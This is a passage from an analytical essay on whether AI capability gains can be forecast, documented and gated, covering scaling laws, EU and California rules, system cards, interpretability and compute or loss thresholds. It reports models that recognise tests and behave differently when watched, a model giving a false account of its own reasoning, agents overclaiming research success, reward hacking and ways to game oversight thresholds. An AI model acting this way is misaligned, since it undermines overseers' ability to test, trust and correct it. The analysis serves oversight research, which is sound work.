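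To see whether the boundary holds over time, they fitted it to one period's models and checked it on the next period's. Together, the periods covered mid-2022 to March 2025, and all but the first lasted three months. On the four of six tests that covered knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, more new models than forecast exceeded the boundary, which kept rising.

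An error of less than two points is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast that ignored compute and used the same maximum score for models of every size had an average error of 3.6 points by this measure, against 2.2 for the curve. The measure also counts how many models exceed the boundary but not by how much, and an overseer may be most interested in the models that exceed it. Three months is also a short horizon. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the whole boundary, in which case developers would find out when the next models exceeded it.

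The comparison with base models suggests that such surprises are likely in mathematics and instruction-following, where base models score far below the boundary and a forecaster has to guess how much of the gap later training will close. On knowledge tests, base models already score close to the boundary, so post-training has little left to add.

### Abilities nobody has listed

Every method so far starts from a test that somebody has chosen. It is much harder to predict from a future loss what a model will be able to do. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. This forecast includes a field and a year, which is more than most forecasts do, but not what the models will be able to do, how well they will do it, or how anyone would check.

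Yudkowsky has remarked that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss chart. The GPT-4 forecast is at most a partial exception, since OpenAI chose the test before predicting the score. Loss alone may not be enough to predict which capabilities a model will have. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss and very different abilities, so a forecaster would also have to know what the developer planned to do after pretraining.

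Loss can also be a poor guide to the overall pace of capability gains. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, but general capability indices kept to their existing trends. Someone who had predicted the new losses exactly and expected capability to speed up too would have been wrong.

### Small trials of designed changes

For a designed change, the developer at least knows what will be different. To find out whether the change helps, developers normally try it on small models, and the result can depend on the scale of the trial. In Davidson's made-up example of mixture-of-experts, the gain in efficiency grows with compute. The table below fills in the steps between the example's two figures, at 10^20 and 10^25 operations, by assuming steady growth. It also adds an invented change that grows at the same rate but starts out harmful:

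| Training compute | Davidson's example | A change that starts out harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10^24 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

In the first case, a developer who ran one trial at 10^20 operations would expect the change to save about 9% of the compute, but it would save 75% at full scale. In the second case, the developer would probably drop the change, although it would eventually cut the compute needed by more than two-thirds. Davidson notes that real changes can help only a little, or even hurt, at small scales.

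Trials at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would show the growth in both cases, and the largest would use a thousandth of the full run's compute. A developer can therefore predict a scale-dependent gain, but has to test for it and then trust an extrapolation. That extrapolation can be large. The transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM was less than thirtyfold, while its estimated advantage at a 2023 compute budget is in the hundreds, with a wide range of error.

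The choice of text for measuring loss can also mislead. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their loss and by their score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama seemed to give better scores for the same loss when they measured loss on C4's own text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. A developer could therefore have picked either collection depending on which text was used to measure loss, a choice that seems to have nothing to do with the collections.

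Even accurate trials of single changes don't predict how well the changes will work together, because the changes' gains can overlap, as they did in the experiments with small transformers. Ten changes that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and few developers would test them all. If developers remove one change at a time from the full recipe, two changes that do the same job will both look useless, much as induction heads did when researchers removed them individually.

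A change can also help a new model more than it helped the old one. If the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is right, a forecast that GPT-6 Astra would gain as much from OpenAI's harness as Sol did would have been about 15 points too low.

Developers can better predict the gain from a technique if they measure it on many models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fits one curve to models' scores without a technique and another to their scores with it. For chain-of-thought prompting, alone or combined with a vote among several answers, curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the scores of stronger ones. Predictions from model size or training compute were less reliable. This is an advantage of designed changes, because developers can try the same prompt on 20 different models but can't move a learned algorithm between models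 as easily. However, they can only test techniques that someone has already thought of.

### Prompts and tools that other people invent

Someone other than the model's developer can specify a designed change. People outside OpenAI came up with "Let's think step by step", and other researchers found the two opening tokens that made the base version of Olmo's 7-billion-weight model much better at mathematics after the Olmo team had released it. In both cases someone could have described the change before using it, but the developer didn't have that description when it released the model.

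A developer can still prepare for inventions without knowing what they will be. Fine-tuning the model on a task before release gives some idea of how well it might later do with a better prompt, because both methods rely on what the weights already support. Fine-tuning is less useful for predicting gains from tools, which can supply things the weights lack.

The developer could also allow a margin for improvements made after training. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, these typically raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the pretraining compute would. Suppose a model scores 20% on a worrying task and its score follows the direct scaling formula, with an invented α of 0.2. Five times the compute would raise the score to 31%, and thirty times would raise it to 44%. A developer whose limit was 40% should be uneasy about releasing the model, even though nobody has yet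 shown how to reach that score. The margin is only a rough precaution, because the survey is old and the improvements varied widely between tasks.

### What is left of the premise

How well a developer can anticipate a gain depends on its source:

| Source of the gain | Whether it will help, and by how much | On which tasks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining with the same recipe | Loss: usually a close forecast | Within a few points on tests where models already beat chance; poorly elsewhere | The compute needed, but not the date |
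| New architecture or data | Roughly, after trials at several scales | Partly, if the developer chose the data for a purpose | When the developer trains the model |
| New post-training methods | Poorly before trying them | Mathematics and instruction-following have the most room to improve | When the developer uses them |
| The developer's own prompts and scaffolding | By testing them on the finished model | The tasks it tests | At once |
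| Other people's prompts and tools | Only as a rough margin | Partly, by fine-tuning before release | Unknown |

The premise does not hold in general, because the most accurate forecasts in the table are for the fall in loss from more training, a gain that nobody designs. Scaling laws work when developers change as little as possible, and a new design is a change. A developer planning a run ten times larger with an old recipe may know more about the result than one planning a same-size run with a new recipe, even if the second developer can explain every line of the new code.

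Designed changes have a different advantage when they apply to a finished model. If a developer can try a prompt or a harness on the actual model in an afternoon, before any customer does, the developer doesn't need to forecast its effect. With a new architecture, however, the developer can observe the full effect only after paying for the full training run.

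## Which gains can be documented

The second premise in the case for designed changes is that developers can document them, because a description exists before anyone uses them. But a capability gain can leave three records: the recipe (what the developer did), the test results (what the system can now do), and the mechanism (how the system does it).

| Gain | Recipe | Test results | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
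| A calculator connected to a chat assistant | The connecting code | Scores with and without it | The calculator's source code, though the model learned when to use it |
| "Let's think step by step" | One sentence | Scores with and without it | Partly known: written steps let the model do more operations in sequence |
| Three more weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 | The length of the run, the problems and the scoring rules | Scores before and after | Mostly unknown |
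| Continuing a sequence from earlier in the text | The ordinary pretraining recipe | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Well described in small models: induction heads |

Developers can record how they produced a gain and test the resulting system, whether the gain comes from a designed change or a learned algorithm. They can write down which tool they added or how long they trained the model. But the recipe for a designed change explains much more about the mechanism. An engineer can learn how the assistant gets long multiplications right by reading the calculator's code, but would learn almost nothing from a pretraining recipe about how the model continues a sequence.

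The first two records can also have gaps. Because training involves chance, another developer who follows a recipe exactly will get somewhat different weights, and their model may lack the ability in question. The Olmo team avoided this problem by publishing saved versions of the model along with the code. Test results cover only the tasks that someone thought to test. For example, transformers had induction heads for years before researchers checked how well they repeat random tokens.

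### What the law requires in writing

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must put in their technical documentation. Most of it concerns how the model was designed and trained, including its architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data sources and filtering, and computation and energy use. Providers must also describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". For models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, providers must also document their evaluation methods and results.

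The annex doesn't require providers to explain how the model works. The closest requirement is to give "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Elsewhere the annex uses "parameters" to mean the model's weights, but nobody could explain the relevance of each of billions of weights, so providers will presumably describe their main settings.

Companies can organize this information with a form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, as the news site The Decoder notes, but the duties in the Act are mandatory. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), these duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

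The *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item. Companies that build products on the model should get their items without asking. The Act's list of information for these companies, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers training data and technical integration but not the reasons for design choices. The public gets a summary of the training content, in a format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The AI Office and national authorities get their items only if the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, so a developer's reasons for a design may stay in its files without any official reading them.

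Signatories also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists what the description contains, including the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority and what it should refuse. Readers can use the description to judge test results by comparing what the model did with what the developer wanted. But the description can't include behavior the developer never intended, such as recognizing a set of tests and printing the expected answers.

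California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses more on results. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to publish the architecture or the reasons for it, though a separate California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of the training data. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53 but must keep the full version for five years.

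### A system card, item by item

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is well over a hundred pages long. It compares with the two laws as follows:

| Item | EU technical documentation | SB 53 public report | Claude Sonnet 4.5's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Required | Not required | Not given |
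| Training data | Type, source, selection and amount | Not required | Kinds of source, briefly |
| Training computation | Required | Not required | Not given |
| Design choices and reasons | Required | Not required | Training methods in general terms |
| Test results | Required for models with systemic risk | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | Most of the document |
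| Mechanism | Not clearly required | Not required | A few experiments on internal activity |

The card gives the least detail about the recipe, which Anthropic could have documented most easily. Companies choose to leave such details out. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it would not disclose the model's size, hardware, training computation, data construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

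Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent a scenario being fake or a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. They hadn't described everything about how the model decides to act, but they had learned that its good results depended partly on recognizing tests, which a table of scores could not have shown.

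GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example of the same imbalance. OpenAI reported the drop in monitorability in its system card, but it was journalists who reported the looped layers.

### How much of a learned algorithm researchers can describe

Researchers have to work out a mechanism from the weights before they can document it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method called circuit tracing, which begins by training a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. The second network has many more units, but only a few are active at once, and each unit tends to respond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. The researchers then trace how the active units influence one another and the model's answer to a single prompt.

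Researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of units estimated the approximate sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school, so documentation based on its explanation would have been wrong.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases showed only part of what the model was doing. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the version built from the imitation units predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases.

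Tracing one short prompt took a person a few hours. At three hours each, the 500 questions of a mathematics test would take 1,500 hours, and at the same success rate of one in four, 375 would remain unexplained. That rate doesn't measure how much of the model anyone understands, since the researchers chose which prompts to try.

The original method also did not explain why each attention head attended to particular tokens. It could show that a head had copied "Brandt" forward, but not how the head had matched the two occurrences of "Ivo", which is the central step in an induction head. Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention later that year.

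Descriptions of what reinforcement learning adds are even less detailed. For a small mathematics model, the description is a list of 13 patterns that seemed to develop, with no explanation of how they work together to solve a problem.

Developers can also change the design to make the mechanism easier to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. They could then isolate the few connections a model needed for a simple task. To close a quotation in computer code, for example, one model recorded whether the opening mark was single or double, then used an attention head to find that mark again and copy its type.

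For a set of such tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. But the researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Companies are therefore unlikely to train their leading models this way.

For now, interpretability is better suited to answering a particular question about a model than to documenting all its abilities. An overseer could reasonably ask developers to investigate whether a model recognizes when it is being tested, but developers could not obey a law that required them to document the mechanism behind every gain.

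### Records that outsiders cannot read

Even a complete description is of little use to an overseer who isn't allowed to see it. METR had unusual access to such material at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data over more than eleven weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR as saying that the material covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation and unreleased models.

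METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

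Anthropic's commercial reason for secrecy is stronger for changes that are easier to write down, so it applies especially to designed changes. If a company published a better training objective, competitors could put it in their own code within days. A description of how Claude's weights add two numbers would help them much less, because they would still have to train a model that could do it.

Secrecy can also affect how a company presents its conclusions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording wasn't false. However,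 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Outside reviewers can find problems that readers of a published summary would probably miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarizing a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

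In September, Anthropic called for the industry to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Giving evaluators private access narrows that gap, though the public then has to trust their judgment. The evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety.

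### Changes that AI systems make

The premise also requires that whoever made a change can explain it, which is less certain now that AI agents do much of the work. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

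METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the index, AI would then account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, or a little under two-fifths of the present rate of 1.9. This division is rough because AI's contribution depends on the people and computation it works with. METR calls its judgment substantially uncertain, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that readers can't examine the reasons for it because Anthropic redacted them.

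Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, estimates what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Because progress also comes from more training computation, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. The model is very simple, but if it is even roughly right, each researcher is now responsible for far more changes than before.

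OpenAI has measured the work of its agents more directly, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

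Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. So they are already good at one of the jobs developers rely on to learn what happened in training. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on agents.

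These agents mostly work on tasks that people give them. OpenAI wrote in its earlier account, published in September, that people still set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

A test by Epoch AI supports this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that people still supply many of the larger ideas and could explain the purpose of most changes, though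 they may know much less about how an agent carried them out.

Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI itself. Its scale draws on Ho's proposal for tracking the automation of research in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. An important boundary is between AI that collaborates with people and AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of the research. If companies published this figure regularly, it could warn overseers that people were losing track of the work. But to know whether anyone understood a particular change, overseers would need a record for that change, with the names of the people who reviewed it.

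### Whether saving the code is enough

Suppose an agent tries 400 learning-rate schedules overnight and a team adopts the best one. The agent's log lists every schedule and its score, which is a more complete record than most people would keep. The team's only reason for choosing this schedule is that it scored highest, but the Olmo team could give much the same reason for its learning rate. The change is at least as well documented as it would be if a person had run the search.

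A harder case is a 3,000-line change that improves the model for reasons nobody on the team can explain. The saved code fully specifies the change, so engineers can rerun it, remove it or study it later, and its named parts make it easier to study than weights. But the code alone doesn't provide the rationale that the EU requires. If an exact copy were enough documentation, every learned algorithm would also be documented, because a weights file stores it perfectly.

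The team could ask the agent to explain the change. The explanation might be correct, but it could also be plausible and wrong, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 but had actually added the numbers another way. Owen and Bye answer the question of whether AI can automate AI research with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Engineers can test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen if they remove part of the change, and then removing that part. If the prediction fails, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

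Such checks take time, and companies are producing far more code to check. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production. If review hours stayed the same, each line would get an eighth of the review time. Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

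## Which gains can be gated

A gate stops work until the developer meets a stated condition. Whether a developer can gate a gain depends mostly on who controls the computing power, the weights and the access to them. No one has to understand the gain. A developer that can't explain how a new model solves equations can still keep the weights on its own servers. The third premise is that developers can gate designed changes because someone decides whether to use them, but that person may not be the developer. If the developer has published the weights, it can't stop a stranger from writing better software around them, however well the stranger documents the code.

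One advantage of designed changes is that an engineer can withhold a single tool from a finished model and leave everything else alone. Learned abilities are stored together in one set of weights, so a developer who withholds the model withholds all of them. Developers can still release a model and partly block some of its abilities, for example with filters that stop dangerous requests and answers. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of this kind: access controls, immediate filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response when users found ways around the other three (Anthropic, 2026).

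### Five places to stop

| Gate | Usual trigger | Gains it catches | Gains it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Planned compute or forecast loss | Those from larger runs | Those from small runs, prompts and tools |
| At checkpoints | Compute used, loss reached or time passed | Learned abilities, if someone has a test for them | Abilities that later training or prompting brings out |
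| Before internal use | The end of training, or a test score | Those that could speed up the developer's own research | New scaffolding for a model already in use |
| Before release | Test scores | Whatever testers can elicit by then | Whatever users elicit later |
| At changes after release | A new tool, more training or a date | The developer's own changes | Other people's changes |

The gate before internal use matters more when a company hasn't released its best model. 机器之心 lists three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, 6.9 points above the company's best released model. Anthropic was already using it internally, so a gate that applied only to releases would not have covered it.

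A delay is a gate only if training cannot begin until a stated condition is met. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on the security of its weights. The time may be useful, but unless the company says what the work has to achieve, training can begin after six weeks whatever the results.

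### Compute thresholds

Compute is the simplest trigger to apply before a training run, because developers have to plan how much they will use. The EU and California both have compute thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later training | Counts | Counts |
| Main duties above it | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report at release; large developers must also assess catastrophic risks |
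| Models below it | The Commission can still designate them | Outside the definition of a frontier model |

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心. Neither law in the table requires a training run to stop at the threshold. The European Commission can later restrict or withdraw a model, but SB 53 gives California no power to block a release.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that Kaplan says advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations and would fall outside California's definition. These totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models having used more. Many of the models below 10^26 may still be above the EU's threshold, but Anthropic hasn't published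 a figure for each model.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. This would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the slowest of the three published estimates above, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need only 10^25 about 27 months later. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

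backslashN worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient (both numbers are guesses), a developer would still need 10^26 to match it.

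Compute thresholds are worst at catching improvements made after training, such as prompts and tools. Suppose a model was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, typical improvements of this kind were equivalent to multiplying training compute by up to 30. An improvement at the top of that range would make the model perform, on the relevant task, like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds.

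An alternative is to limit the total compute that a company spends on improving AI, including its experiments. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work that such a limit would cover. The definition includes some harmless work to avoid missing work that speeds up progress, and it treats anything that uses little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing the whole field but less sense for judging one model, because adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" to a prompt takes almost no compute and can quadruple a score. Regulators would also need to see how companies divide their compute, which is one of three things that Anthropic proposes to measure for the public.

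### Limits on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are becoming less useful as models' reasoning becomes less informative. Unlike a plain delay, a pause under this proposal would start at a measured limit and could end only when the milestone was reached.

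Loss falls with better methods as well as larger runs, so a loss limit still applies to a more efficient recipe that would stay under a compute threshold. For this reason, a METR employee known as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, while there is still time to stop.

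Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. At its average rate of improvement since February, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. If developers want a limit in that range, they have little time to agree on it.

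They would first have to agree on units. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a passage of 400 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 76 (the numbers are invented):

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
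|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Developer B | 125 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, A could continue and B would have to stop. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy, and dividing by characters does solve this part of the problem. But the companies also test on different texts. On Anthropic's own scale, even the first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313. If regulators had applied OpenAI's range to Anthropic's numbers without adjustment, they would have had to ban every Claude model.

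Kaplan also objects that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most.

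Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from the training text. Each could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a broad index of finished models, the company would have to make a worse product or lie about the results. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

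Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to use smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in the reward for any one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In support, Kaplan compares four models that entered post-training together. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, their scores improved as the base model got stronger:

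| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test. The comparison also doesn't quite test the argument, which would require two equally capable models, one with a strong base and light reinforcement learning and the other with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI's finding that lower loss makes reasoning harder to monitor is evidence against the argument. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects monitors to improve along with the models they monitor.

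The objection about reinforcement learning is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose such a limit. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Another approach is to make the dangerous ability itself the trigger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons. Testers might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The source of the ability doesn't matter, so in principle these tests catch gains from design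 and training equally well.

In practice, test results depend on when developers test and how hard they try to bring an ability out. The early frameworks set fairly definite schedules. Anthropic's 2023 policy set an interval of three months between tests. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough, so a designed change could trigger tests by itself.

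Later versions rely less on fixed intervals:

| Framework | When it calls for an assessment | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Reports on all deployed models, with updates on single models in between | Earlier tests lacked some basic techniques, which Anthropic then began to track |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Before major releases, for significant new internal agents, and when new features or conditions make an old assessment out of date | Tests should bring out what a capable attacker could |
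| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Regularly for its most powerful models, with early-warning levels below the real thresholds | Testers try to supply the scaffolding that later systems are likely to have |

OpenAI's version also sets gates at different points depending on a model's ability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

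Anthropic's October 2024 review shows how these gates can fail. The company had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to elicit the model's abilities better. It then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. Some tests had also left out chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, although researchers had known about both for years. Anthropic thought these tests were unlikely to have underestimated the model's abilities by much.

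The policy had also promised that a model would pass its tests by a wide enough margin that one with six times the effective compute would still be safe. Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't establish such a margin with confidence. Even a reliable sixfold margin would have covered only the bottom of the 5- to 30-fold range for improvements after training. Based on that survey, Epoch AI recommended that companies restrict a model if later additions are likely to make it dangerous.

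It can also be hard to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold it used at the time, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says Anthropic had hoped the whole industry could use capability thresholds to know when to act together, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" instead.

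Outside specialists have similar doubts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on testing, warned that evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Amodei's outline for legislation

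Most of these gates are company promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for making some of them law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors without people), and pacing the frontier. However, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

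AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes limits under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. The wait would gate one kind of internal use, which current thresholds largely don't cover. The power to block would add a consequence, which a fixed delay lacks. But the wait begins when a new model finishes training, so it would not apply if a company made an old model twice as useful for research by giving it a much better harness.

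The plan also faces a political objection. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise suggests that the companies may want to protect their market position and block new competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

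Whether the objection is right depends on the gate. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one, and a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more developers than one of 10^26. Exempting companies with low revenue would reduce this problem, and SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But if a wait of 60 to 90 days applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would mainly slow the leaders and give others time to catch up. Whether the gates would work is also a separate question from what the companies' motives are.

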